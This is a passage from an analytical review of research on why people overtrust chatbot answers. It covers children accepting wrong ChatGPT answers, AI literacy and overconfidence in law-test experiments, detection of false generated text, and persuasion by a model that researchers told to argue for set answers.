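For *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (2024), Solyst, Yang and colleagues held workshops with 26 middle-school girls in two science outreach programmes in the United States. Ten of the girls had heard of ChatGPT. The researchers showed them screenshots of five ChatGPT answers, three of which were wrong, and each girl marked every answer as correct, incorrect or unsure on her own sheet. The girls marked the wrong answers as correct 59% of the time.

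| Wrong answer | Girls who called it correct |
|---|---|
| A long multiplication | 51% |
| A list of papers on machine learning | 55% |
| Steps for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs | 73% |

The researchers had already shown the girls gift lists that ChatGPT had written for boys and for girls, and discussed with them how its output could be biased. They had not yet told the girls that ChatGPT gets facts wrong, so the result does not show that children ignore warnings about false answers.

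Solyst and colleagues identified two main reasons the girls accepted wrong answers. The first was that the answers looked professional, which they call aesthetic legitimacy. Girls trusted the Google Docs instructions because the steps were numbered, and the list of papers because it gave dates and plausible titles. The second was perceived transparency, meaning that the answer seemed to show how ChatGPT had reached it. One girl accepted the multiplication because ChatGPT had gone through the usual steps, but a language model can write out such steps without having used them to get the answer.

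The girls' ideas about the technology also played a part. They compared ChatGPT to Google, to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and to a calculator. One was shocked by the multiplication error because she had "thought there was no chance it would get a math question wrong". The problem was 32,874 × 34,918, and Solyst and colleagues give ChatGPT's answer as 1,147,010. Rounding both numbers down to 30,000 gives 900 million, so a girl could have found the error without knowing anything about AI. But someone who thinks she is reading a calculator's output has no reason to check it.

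In one of the two groups, some girls noticed a problem in the working and did the multiplication themselves, and others copied them. In that group, 36% accepted the answer, compared with 67% in the other, where few tried the calculation. Seeing the working therefore reassured some girls and helped others find the mistake.

The workshops are early evidence from a small sample, and without a comparison with children who knew more about AI, they can't show that low AI literacy caused the errors. The girls in one group had attended earlier sessions on computing, but they accepted 61% of the wrong answers, compared with 57% in the other group. The girls also did not rate their confidence. The screenshots date from 2024 at the latest, and many chatbots can now run a program to do arithmetic, so the belief that they calculate reliably is less mistaken than it was.

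Later work suggests that older users also judge by appearance. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) found that students often rely on intuition instead of checking answers systematically. Participants in the public health study that produced the risk taxonomy thought a list could make an answer seem complete. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites research by Kim and colleagues in which users were more sensitive to whether a model's answers were consistent than to whether they were correct. A chatbot that gave the same wrong date every time could therefore seem reliable.

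### Literacy, trust and wrong answers in newer studies

Some newer studies test this more directly. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found that people with less understanding of language models reported trusting them more for health information and being more confident in deciding when to rely on them. This supports the argument that people trust AI because they know little about it, but trusting a model in general is different from believing a particular wrong answer.

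*The Decision to Verify* (2026) looked at what people concluded after a chatbot gave them a right or wrong answer. People who trusted chatbots more were more likely to reach the correct answer when the chatbot was right but less likely when it was wrong, so trust led them to accept its answers either way. People with higher digital literacy did better when the chatbot was wrong. However, digital literacy is broader than AI literacy, and people who are good at searching the web may catch a chatbot's errors without knowing how it works.

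*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) measured AI literacy with a test and examined whether it altered any of ten relationships in a model of trust in an AI assistant. The only difference was that people with higher scores noticed more clearly whether the assistant had several functions or just one. This gives little support to the idea that people with high and low scores form trust in different ways, though how much they trusted the assistant may still have differed.

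Frequent use may explain trust in chatbots better than ignorance does. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 63% to 70% of respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat for information on subjects such as health, law and elections, and use was the strongest predictor of trust. People may trust chatbots because they have found the answers useful, or use chatbots because they already trust them. Regular users in the US survey understood chatbots no better than other people did, so use could also increase trust without increasing knowledge.

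The link between AI literacy and trust also depends on how researchers measure literacy. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), a study of 934 people, those who rated their own AI literacy higher trusted generative AI much more (β = .69). Zhou and colleagues tested people's knowledge and found the opposite relationship.

### When ignorance leads to distrust

Knowing little about AI can also make people trust it too little. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on nonsensical answers from ChatGPT. People with a background in computer science or a lot of experience with language models treated these answers as errors and carried on. Novices thought the model was acting of its own accord, and some came to fear AI in general. Tully and colleagues likewise found that people with low AI literacy were more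 afraid of AI's effect on humanity, even though they were more willing to use it. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* cites earlier research in which people who knew little about AI had mostly negative attitudes to it.

An average can hide these opposite errors. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time, and half of a group of novices expect it to be right 95% of the time while the other half expect 45%. Their average expectation is 70%, so the group's overestimation is zero, although every member is wrong by 25 points. If a group of experts all expected between 65% and 75%, their average could also be 70%, and a study that compared only averages would find no effect of literacy. Researchers can avoid this by also measuring how far each person's expectation is from the chatbot's accuracy, in either direction.

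## Why people who rate their AI knowledge highly can also be overconfident

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments in which people who rated their technical understanding of AI highly judged their own work with a chatbot slightly less accurately than others did. The journal *Computers in Human Behavior* published the experiments under a new title in October 2025. The results suggest that knowing too little about chatbots is not the only reason people trust them. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence" in *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news release from Aalto University, the Finnish university that led the research.

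The experiments found only a weak link between overconfidence and how much people thought they knew about AI, which may differ from what they actually knew. People who worked without AI overestimated their scores as much as those who used it.

### Two experiments with law-school test problems

In the first experiment, 246 people in the United States solved 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. In one problem, they read a short argument about fooling lie detectors and chose which of five statements the author implied. Each problem appeared beside a chat window running GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024. Participants had to send the model at least one prompt per problem, with no upper limit. They could copy the whole problem with a button and paste it into the chat.

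After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". At the end, they estimated how many of the 20 problems they had solved. They filled in SNAIL, a questionnaire on which people rate their own AI literacy, only after making this estimate.

On average, they solved 12.98 problems but thought they had solved 16.50. Nobody solved more than 16, so the average estimate was higher than the best score.

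GPT-4o working alone solved an average of 13.65 problems over 100 runs, slightly more than the people using it. Participants guessed that it would have solved 17.74 on average. Their average is somewhat unreliable because the guesses vary more than is possible for numbers between 0 and 20, so some people must have entered scores outside that range. But the two subgroups with a plausible spread averaged 17.68 and 18.00, so participants probably did overestimate the model by about four problems. They also thought they had done about one problem worse than the model alone, which was nearly right. Much of their overconfidence in their own work may therefore have been overconfidence in the chatbot's answers.

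They could barely tell which of their answers were wrong. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. They scored about 62% on the pair measure of discrimination described earlier, where 50% is chance.

In the news release, Welsch suggests that people missed the cues they needed because they usually pasted in a problem and accepted the reply, and that more prompting might help. When the researchers asked participants how they had used the chatbot, 59% described relying on it heavily, often by copying and pasting. These participants overestimated their scores by 3.8 problems. Another 31 people described the chatbot as a partner and wrote things like "we did this". They scored no better but overestimated their scores by 5.1 problems. This second group is small, but its results don't suggest that working more closely with a chatbot makes people better judges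 of the result.

The second experiment had 452 participants and added a group who solved the same problems without AI. The researchers also promised extra pay for accurate estimates, in case people in the first experiment had not tried hard to judge their scores.

| Group | People | Problems solved | Estimate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with GPT-4o | 246 | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
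| Second experiment, with GPT-4o | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Second experiment, without AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

These figures come from the preprint. Dolan (2025), reporting on the journal version in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, gave the same rounded averages for the first experiment. Participants solved 13 problems and estimated that they had solved 17.

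The promise of pay did not make people more accurate, though the bonus was only 50 pence.

### People overestimated as much without AI

In the second experiment, people with GPT-4o solved 3.6 more problems than people without it, and their estimates were 3.5 higher. Both groups therefore overestimated their scores by almost the same amount. This does not fit the claim in the news release's title that AI use makes people overestimate their performance.

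The first experiment gave a different impression because it had no group without AI. Fernandes and colleagues instead compared their participants with 3,543 people who had solved the same problems unaided for a 2021 study by Jansen and colleagues, and the AI users overestimated more. The comparison in the second experiment is better because both groups took part in the same study under the same promise of pay. However, the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people they had recruited for the group without AI, and only five of the 250 in the AI group. They excluded most of them for finishing too quickly, which may have changed the average of the group without AI.

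The difficulty of the test may partly explain why both groups overestimated their scores. Psychologists have often found that people overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones. The law-school problems were hard, since people working alone solved fewer than half of them.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did badly on tests of reasoning, grammar and humour greatly overestimated how well they had done, while people who did well slightly underestimated it. This pattern is known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Kruger and Dunning attributed the overestimates to a lack of metacognition, because people need much the same skills to recognise a good answer as to produce one. For example, someone who cannot tell a valid argument from an invalid one will choose wrong answers and not notice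 the mistakes.

The pattern can also arise without any such deficit. Suppose everyone guesses that they solved 13 problems, regardless of their actual score. Someone who solved seven overestimates by six, and someone who solved 17 underestimates by four. Low scorers overestimate the most because overestimation is the guess minus the score. Luck adds to the effect because the lowest scorers include people who had a bad day and whose guesses reflect how well they usually do. For this reason, *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), an analysis of Canadian adults' skills, avoids subtracting scores from self-assessments.

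Fernandes and colleagues tried to avoid this difficulty with a statistical model. It gives each person an underlying level of skill, which determines how many problems they are likely to solve. To predict a person's estimate, the model adds a number called bias to their skill and divides the result by a number called noise. Each group has its own bias and noise.

- Bias moves everyone's estimate in the same direction. A value above zero means that the group tends to overestimate.
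- Noise describes how weakly estimates follow skill. At a value of 1, a more skilled person's estimate is higher by as much as the skill warrants. Above 1, estimates move towards the middle of the scale, so weak and strong performers give similar ones.

The researchers identify a Dunning-Kruger effect only when bias is above zero and noise is above 1. The estimates below use the typical values for the first experiment to show what this means for someone who solves 10 problems and someone who solves 16.

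| Group | Bias | Noise | Estimate of someone who solves 10 | Estimate of someone who solves 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI (2021 data) | 0.23 | 1.78 | 11.0 | 14.5 |
| With GPT-4o | 0.45 | 1.01 | 13.4 | 18.0 |

Without AI, the weaker person overestimates their score by one problem and the stronger person underestimates theirs by one and a half, which is the classic pattern. With GPT-4o, both overestimate. In the second experiment, noise was again clearly above 1 without AI (1.53) and close to 1 with AI (1.13).

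### Why the effect vanished with AI

Fernandes and colleagues conclude from the noise values that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI. In the first experiment, however, the lowest scorers overestimated more than the highest scorers, although Dolan's article describes everyone as overestimating by the same amount. The 110 people with the lowest scores solved 10.8 problems on average and thought they had solved 15.3, about 4.5 too many. The 22 people with the highest score, 16, overestimated by 1.7. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because someone who solves 16 out of 20 problems cannot overestimate by more than four.

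The noise was probably lower because GPT-4o made people's scores more alike. Most participants gave the same problems to the same model and received largely the same answers, and more than half solved 14, 15 or 16 problems. Accepting the answers kept poor reasoners from getting poor scores, but it also meant that good reasoners didn't use the skill that might have revealed the mistakes. As a result, scores depended more on the model than on the user and were less related to how well the user could judge an argument.

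Fernandes and colleagues say that AI may have made people equally skilled but left them unaware of how well they were doing. The Dunning-Kruger effect vanished because weak performers scored about as well as strong ones, and strong performers no longer underestimated themselves as they usually do, but neither group became good at judging its own work.

### Koch's account of output and self-assessment

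*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) argues that it is too simple to say, as many people have, that generative AI makes the Dunning-Kruger effect worse. The quality of people's work is a fair guide to what they understand when they work alone, but not when they use a chatbot, because even a beginner can then produce an essay that looks like an expert's.

Koch calls this "metacognitive decoupling". In Koch's account, AI improves people's output much more than their understanding, and people then judge themselves by the output, so their confidence matches their real competence no better than before, or worse. Koch expects the problem to be smaller for people who have another source of information about their competence, such as subject expertise or feedback from someone else.

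One of Koch's examples is a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with almost 1,000 school students. Students who practised mathematics with a chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better than other students during practice but 17% worse on a later test without it. A version of the chatbot designed to protect learning largely avoided the loss. Students who judged their mathematical ability by their practice results would have badly overestimated it.

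The law-school experiments fit Koch's account in one respect. People's estimates of their performance rose almost exactly as much as their performance did, so they still overestimated themselves by about the same amount.

The first experiment doesn't fit well with the idea that people judge their own ability by their output. If they did, solving 20 problems with a capable chatbot should have raised their opinion of their own reasoning. Beforehand, participants thought on average that they would solve 11.64 problems without AI, and afterwards they thought they would have solved 11.61. They seem to have credited ChatGPT instead, since they ranked its reasoning above that of 70% of other AI systems before the task and 76% after it. A single session may be too short to change how people see themselves, and students who use a chatbot all year might respond differently.

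Koch's paper synthesizes other people's studies and contains no new data. Koch notes that the direct evidence covers few kinds of task.

### How strongly self-rated literacy is linked to overestimation

The table shows how each of the three parts of SNAIL correlated with people's overestimation, estimates, and actual scores when they used GPT-4o. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation.

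| | Technical understanding | Critical appraisal | Practical application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation, first experiment | .21* | .10 | .05 |
| Overestimation, second experiment | .20* | .14* | .09 |
| Estimated score, first experiment | .17* | .14* | .10 |
| Estimated score, second experiment | .18* | .21* | .19* |
| Actual score, first experiment | −.06 | .06 | .06 |
| Actual score, second experiment | −.04 | .08 | .12 |

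People who rated their technical understanding higher gave higher estimates of their own performance but did not solve more problems, so they overestimated themselves more. The result was similar in both experiments, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The link is weak, however. With a correlation of .21, self-rated technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. In the first experiment, someone whose rating was one standard deviation above average would typically overestimate by about 4.3 problems, and someone one standard deviation below average by about 2.7. If the same linear trend held, even someone who gave the lowest possible rating on every technical statement would overestimate by about two problems.

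People who rated themselves highly on critical appraisal, which includes recognising the weaknesses of AI, did not overestimate any less than others, even though this might seem the most useful part of AI literacy for judging a chatbot's answers. In the second experiment, they overestimated slightly more.

The evidence on discrimination is less consistent. People with higher technical ratings were somewhat worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones in the second experiment (r = −.21), but the correlation was weaker and not significant in the first (r = −.10).

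*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) also reports that students' ratings of their own AI competence did not predict how they managed their use of a chatbot in a science task or how well they did.

### Does literacy breed overconfidence?

For Welsch's statement to be true, AI literacy would have to cause overconfidence. The experiments leave at least three other possibilities open.

People who rate their AI knowledge highly may not be especially literate. As Verí's pooled studies showed, self-ratings and test scores hardly agree. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which introduces a test for adults, describes self-rated knowledge as a "feeling of knowing" and notes that in other subjects, too, it often has little relation to what people know. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people who know little about AI may overrate their expertise, just as weak performers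 overrate their test results. They found that people who think they understand AI overestimate themselves slightly more, but this doesn't show whether people who do understand it overestimate themselves more, less or equally.

Participants' confidence in their answers could also have raised their literacy ratings. They rated their literacy after working on 20 problems with ChatGPT, and they hadn't been told which answers were right. Someone who believed they had just solved 17 of the problems had a new reason to feel competent with AI. Researchers could rule this out by giving people the questionnaire a week before the task.

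Finally, the link may have nothing to do with AI. People who rate themselves generously on a questionnaire may also overestimate their scores on a logic test. If so, self-rated technical understanding should also be linked to overestimation among people who work without AI. The second experiment included such a group, but the preprint is inconsistent about whether the group's AI literacy was measured. Fernandes and colleagues write in their results that correlations, including those with AI literacy, were similar in this group. However, they state in their methods that they did not give SNAIL to the group, and their table of its correlations contains no literacy figures. They evidently did not measure it, so the most informative comparison is missing.

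The literacy result is not a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger effect, although the news release also describes it as one. That effect concerns skill at the task people are judging, which here was solving logic problems. Self-rated AI literacy was unrelated to how many problems people solved, so it cannot be used as a measure of that skill. In a reversal, the best problem-solvers would overestimate their performance the most, but in these experiments they overestimated it the least.

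### A better model would change the result

GPT-4o got about a third of the problems wrong, and the people in the experiments overestimated their scores by about four problems. If a model had instead solved 19 out of 20, and users had accepted its answers but still thought they had solved 17, they would have underestimated their scores by two.

The result for literacy would change too, because self-rated understanding was linked to people's estimates but not to their scores. In the first experiment, someone one standard deviation above average in technical understanding would typically estimate 17.1, compared with 15.9 for someone one standard deviation below.

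| Self-rated technical understanding | Estimate | Error if they solve 13 | Error if they solve 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17.1 | 4.1 too high | 1.9 too low |
| Low | 15.9 | 2.9 too high | 3.1 too low |

People who rate their AI knowledge highly are less accurate than others with the weaker model but more accurate with the better one, where the same correlation would suggest that AI literacy improves accuracy.

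The score of 19 is hypothetical, and people's estimates would probably rise as they got used to a better model. But people who solved 19 problems could not overestimate their score by more than one. The large overestimation in these experiments therefore depended on using a 2024 model that often failed the test. People could overestimate by a lot again on harder work, where current models are still wrong a third of the time and their users expect them to be right.

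### Three explanations for the link

Even a weak link needs an explanation, and each of the three main candidates predicts something different.

Real knowledge of AI could make people overconfident. Someone who knows how to word a prompt, and has read that language models can pass law exams, has good reason to expect a strong result. They may also believe that they would notice a bad answer. But knowing how a model was trained does not help them find the flaw in an argument about lie detectors. Verí similarly distinguishes knowing about AI from knowing when to rely on it, and points out that a person can be good at one and poor at the other. If this explanation is right, people who score high on an AI literacy test should be more overconfident than others who rate their AI knowledge equally highly.

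Using AI often could also make people overconfident, even without any knowledge of how it works. Frequent users see many plausible answers and seldom find out which were wrong, so both their trust in the chatbot and their opinion of their own skill may grow. Among the Louisville students described earlier, those with more experience of generative AI rated their literacy higher but did not do better on the test, which fits this explanation. The law-school experiments support it less, because practical application, the part of SNAIL closest to everyday use, had the weakest link with overestimation.

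The simplest explanation is that some people tend to rate themselves highly in general. This explanation doesn't assume that AI affects anyone, and it fits the finding that people with high self-ratings were more confident but no more successful. All three parts of SNAIL also correlated with people's average confidence in their individual answers, as one would expect if some people rate themselves highly throughout. The explanation fits less well with the finding that only technical understanding was linked to overestimation in both experiments, since a general tendency should affect all three parts similarly. Perhaps a high rating for technical understanding is a better sign of this tendency, because most people without training have little basis for one. On average, participants rated themselves more than a point lower on this part than on the other two.

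| Explanation | Who should overestimate most | Same link when people work without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| False security from knowledge | People with high scores on an AI literacy test | No |
| Habit of use | Frequent users, whatever they know | No |
| General tendency to rate oneself highly | People with high self-ratings, whatever they know | Yes |

To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to record people's AI use, self-ratings and test scores before the task, then have some people do it with a chatbot and others without one. Until then, a general tendency to rate oneself highly is the simplest explanation, but the others remain possible.

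### Self-rated literacy and careful use

People who rate their own AI literacy highly can also have more careful habits. In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, Hossain (2026) surveyed 382 students at a US public university about how they used language models for academic writing. Hossain sorted the students into four types by which of four sets of statements they agreed with most.

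| Type | Students | Typical use of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 131 | For chosen purposes, with checks on the output and control over the ideas |
| Instrumental | 118 | For limited jobs such as outlining or rephrasing |
| Dialogic | 116 | As a partner for developing a text over several rounds |
| Dependent | 17 | To write the text, which the student then hardly revises |

Students who rated their AI literacy higher were more likely to be Strategic than any other type. The difference was largest between Strategic and Dependent students. When Hossain held other traits constant, including previous experience with AI, each additional point of literacy on a seven-point scale divided the odds of being Dependent rather than Strategic by about nine.

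That figure overstates the link because Hossain's literacy score averages two scales, one for knowledge and judgement and one for previous experience. If experience stays the same, students have to gain two points in knowledge and judgement to raise the average by one, so each point on that scale cuts the odds to about a third. The difference is still considerable, but it is uncertain because only 17 students were Dependent.

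By contrast, students who had used AI more widely were less likely to be Strategic, which somewhat supports the idea that habit makes people less careful. But Hossain's method may have produced part of this result. In open answers, 13% of students said they refused to use AI on principle, and the sorting counted such students as Strategic. People who refuse to use AI naturally have little experience with it, so counting them as Strategic makes experience look more typical of the other types.

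The finding about literacy shares a weakness with the law-school experiments because both rely on what people say about themselves. One literacy statement was "I can detect errors and bias in AI-generated content", and one statement for the Strategic type was about verifying facts against authoritative sources. A student who thinks highly of her own judgement could agree with both, even if she finds few errors.

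Hossain's results are compatible with those of Fernandes and colleagues, because people who use AI carefully can still be overconfident. Like the analyst who overestimated how many errors she spotted, a student may check and improve a chatbot's draft and still be too sure that it is correct. To find out whether Strategic students are less overconfident than others, researchers could give both groups texts with a known number of errors, ask them how many they think they found, and count how many they actually found.

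## Why false statements in generated text are hard to detect

People often confuse looking for signs that a machine wrote a text with looking for signs that the text is false. Only the second protects them from overconfidence in a chatbot's answers.

### Recognising a machine and recognising a falsehood

Some people are very good at recognising machine-written text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors…*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to judge whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 non-fiction articles. The AI articles came from three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article.

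These readers relied heavily on particular words to recognise machine-written text, and a chatbot may use those words in true and false statements alike. Suppose a chatbot writes ten paragraphs about a town's history and gets the date wrong in three. A reader with this skill would probably recognise all ten as machine-written, but she would not know which three dates to correct. Someone who asked the chatbot herself doesn't need the skill, because she already knows a chatbot wrote the answer.

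Knowing whether a person or a language model wrote each text can help readers a little when they see a mixture of both. A website might have 50 articles by people, five of them false, and 50 by a language model, ten of them false. A reader who believes only the articles by people avoids ten false articles, but she also rejects 40 true ones and still believes five false ones. Labels such as "Made with AI" can also make readers doubt true text. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI labels made news headlines seem less accurate, even when the headlines were true or people had written them.

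People can also recognise false statements without being able to tell that an AI wrote them. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) showed 697 people tweets on subjects such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth theory. Twitter users wrote some of the tweets, and GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020, wrote the rest. Participants judged whether each tweet was true and whether a person or an AI had written it.

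| Tweet | Right about whether it was true | Right about who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| True, by a person | 72% | 67% |
| True, by GPT-3 | 84% | 34% |
| False, by a person | 92% | 60% |
| False, by GPT-3 | 89% | 40% |

Participants tended to think that a person had written a tweet, whether the author was a person or GPT-3, so overall they identified the author no better than chance. Yet they recognised about nine in ten false tweets as false. They believed GPT-3's false tweets slightly more often than false tweets written by people, and its true tweets considerably more often than true tweets written by people.

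The high scores are weak evidence of how well readers detect false statements from today's chatbots. Spitale and colleagues asked GPT-3 for well-known misconceptions, which many participants had probably already heard along with the rebuttal, whereas few readers have a prior opinion about an invented date or dosage. Participants' confidence in their ability to recognise disinformation rose during the experiment from 3.05 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, although the researchers had not yet told them their scores.

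Two newer papers by Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) use a website where visitors rate news texts separately for authorship and truth. *Can Humans Tell?* concludes that people cannot distinguish machine-written from human-written text. Its evidence is weak, because people had written only about 2% of the texts, which suggests that fewer than 50 of the 2,318 judgements were about human-written texts. *Interrupting the Chain* analyses 2,438 judgements by 504 people. For true texts by language models, 45% of judgements were right about authorship and 66% about truth. For false ones, 59% were right about authorship and 75% about truth. The seven models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, and current models may write more convincing falsehoods.

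### Why false statements read like true ones

Readers who cannot check a text tend to judge it by how it is written. Fluency, detail and a confident tone used to be reasonable signs of knowledge. Zhang, Huang and colleagues explain that polished prose once took a lot of education and editing, so it was a sign, though an imperfect one, of the writer's competence. People can now produce polished prose with a language model and almost no effort.

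The old habit of treating polish as a sign of accuracy can make readers overconfident in generated text. Suppose half of the articles on a subject are accurate, and that 80% of the accurate articles and 40% of the inaccurate ones are polished. Out of 100 articles, 40 are polished and accurate and 20 are polished and inaccurate, so a reader can be 67% sure that a polished article is accurate. Now suppose a language model writes the articles, and all of them are polished but still only half are accurate. A reader who still feels 67% sure of a polished article overestimates its chance of being accurate by 17 percentage points.

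This would explain why people who cannot tell true statements from false ones tend to believe too much rather than too little.

Precise details can also mislead readers. A person who writes that a bridge opened on 14 May 1931 has probably looked it up, but a language model can produce an exact date as easily as "in the 1930s".

Chatbots also often mention research, reports or experts without identifying them. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) detected such language in 32% of answers in a large collection of real conversations, but found a written-out web address in only 1.3%. The 32% figure is probably too high, since a small audit suggested that about a third of the detections were wrong. The 1.3% figure may be too low, because saved conversations do not always preserve links.

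Two studies suggest that readers struggle to detect false statements in fluent text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues asked 81 people to rate true and fabricated summaries. When participants saw no indication of the evidence behind the summaries, they rated fluent fabrications 6.28 on average and true summaries 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more fluent and plausible, and that people also overrate longer answers. The plausibility result is partly true by definition, since an implausible error is one that readers easily notice.

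### Learning from an adviser's record

Even if people can't tell which answers are false, they might learn from experience how far to trust a chatbot. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. Students in the first two experiments got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing.

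Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. The researchers instructed it to argue for a particular answer, true or false. Depending on the participant's group, it argued for the correct answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people changed their answer.

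In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, the adviser changed the minds of 95% of students when it had always been right and 80% when it had been right half the time. It still changed the minds of 61% when it had been wrong on all four earlier questions.

The conversations also made students much more confident in their own answers. On the fifth question, average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The researchers treat 0% confidence as a pure guess, which is right half the time, so these ratings correspond to beliefs of about 61% and 88% that the answer was right. By this calculation, overestimation grew from about 10 points to about 41. Accuracy had little chance to improve because the adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

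The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who received no feedback. The adviser now persuaded 90% of them when it had always been right, 88% when it had been right half the time, and 89% when it had always been wrong.

The third experiment made the students harder to persuade. For the fifth question, each of the 420 students now got the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The adviser argued for the wrong answer, so everyone who followed it gave up a correct one. The researchers randomly chose which students received feedback. For some students, they also replaced the conversation with a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons.

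| Students who gave up their correct answer | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the consistently wrong adviser persuaded 48% of students and the helpful one 38%. The difference is not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that students preferred the wrong adviser, but they did not learn to trust it less. Conversations persuaded 42% of students overall and hints 17%, so the model's arguments had an effect beyond its choice of answer.

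Feedback also had a drawback. Among students who had learned that the helpful adviser was right four times, 67% followed it when it was wrong, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback. An adviser's record can help people decide how much to trust it on average, but not which of its answers are false, so feedback on past answers can reduce overestimation without improving discrimination.

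In the fourth experiment, 263 adults received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all got feedback. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, 83% of those advised by GPT-5 accepted its answer, compared with 50% of those advised by a person. Participants could not yet know how reliable their adviser was, and the researchers had not told them whether it was a person or an AI. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and falls only when people see evidence of errors.

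The researchers told these models to defend falsehoods, whereas an ordinary chatbot is not wrong every time and its mistakes are usually unintended. The participants also had no financial reason to answer correctly. The models' age matters less than in most experiments because the researchers chose the answers, and a newer model would probably argue for them at least as well.

### Why everyday use gives little feedback

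Feedback in the experiments showed immediately and clearly whether the adviser was right. Jones and colleagues give several reasons why such feedback is rare outside a laboratory. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, which makes errors hard for them to notice. The effects of bad advice about diet or investments may take years to appear. If an employer rejects an application that a chatbot helped write, the cause may be the letter, the applicant's experience or a stronger candidate. Some questions, such as why a friendship ended, never get a definite answer.

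The feedback people get may also be too favourable. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 20 answers, four of them false, and she discovers only one of the errors. The chatbot was right 80% of the time, but it appears to her to have been right 95% of the time. Even if her confidence exactly matches the record she has seen, she will overestimate its accuracy by 15 percentage points.

People may follow advice even when they suspect it is wrong. In the second experiment, students without feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often. In the first, students who had received feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as unreliable, yet most of them followed it and ended up with false answers.

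### The cost of checking

Users can check a chatbot's answers themselves, but this takes time. A chatbot can write 20 factual statements in a few seconds. Looking them all up would take a user 40 minutes at two minutes each. If one is false and the user doesn't know which, checking five gives a 25% chance of finding it.

Most checks also find nothing wrong. An estimated 4% to 21% of the definite answers from the four leading models discussed earlier were wrong, so a user who checked 100 such answers would find about 79 to 96 correct. As models improve, checks find errors less often, so people may check less and therefore notice a smaller share of the errors that remain.

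Checking can also require knowledge the user lacks. A patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together can find the official leaflets, but she may not understand them well enough to tell whether the chatbot has summarised them correctly. Some of the eight chatbot users whom Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* also mentioned the effort of verifying sources.

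### How often people check and what prompts them

Most people report that they check at least some answers. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US users and found that they checked mainly by looking for information elsewhere or inspecting the sources. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. Of those who described their habits, 38% said they always verified its output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. The 38% is probably too high, because some of the people who claimed to verify everything also admitted to accepting summaries without checking them.

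Some participants said they checked more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences, for example in a university essay. Others checked when an answer seemed wrong, unclear or strange. People who rely on this second habit can catch clumsy errors but miss fluent ones, which don't seem strange. Among people who had noticed hallucinations, 58% said they had recognised them by the poor quality of the content, but this figure leaves out the hallucinations they missed.

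Records of real conversations show what people do without relying on their memory. Biswas and Lin studied exchanges with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity from 2023 to 2025, which users had shared publicly or agreed to make available. They found 368,644 cases in which a user replied to an answer that could be checked. A language model sorted the replies into three kinds:

- accepting, when the user simply carried on
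- checking, when the user asked for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?"
- challenging, when the user disputed the answer or offered a correction

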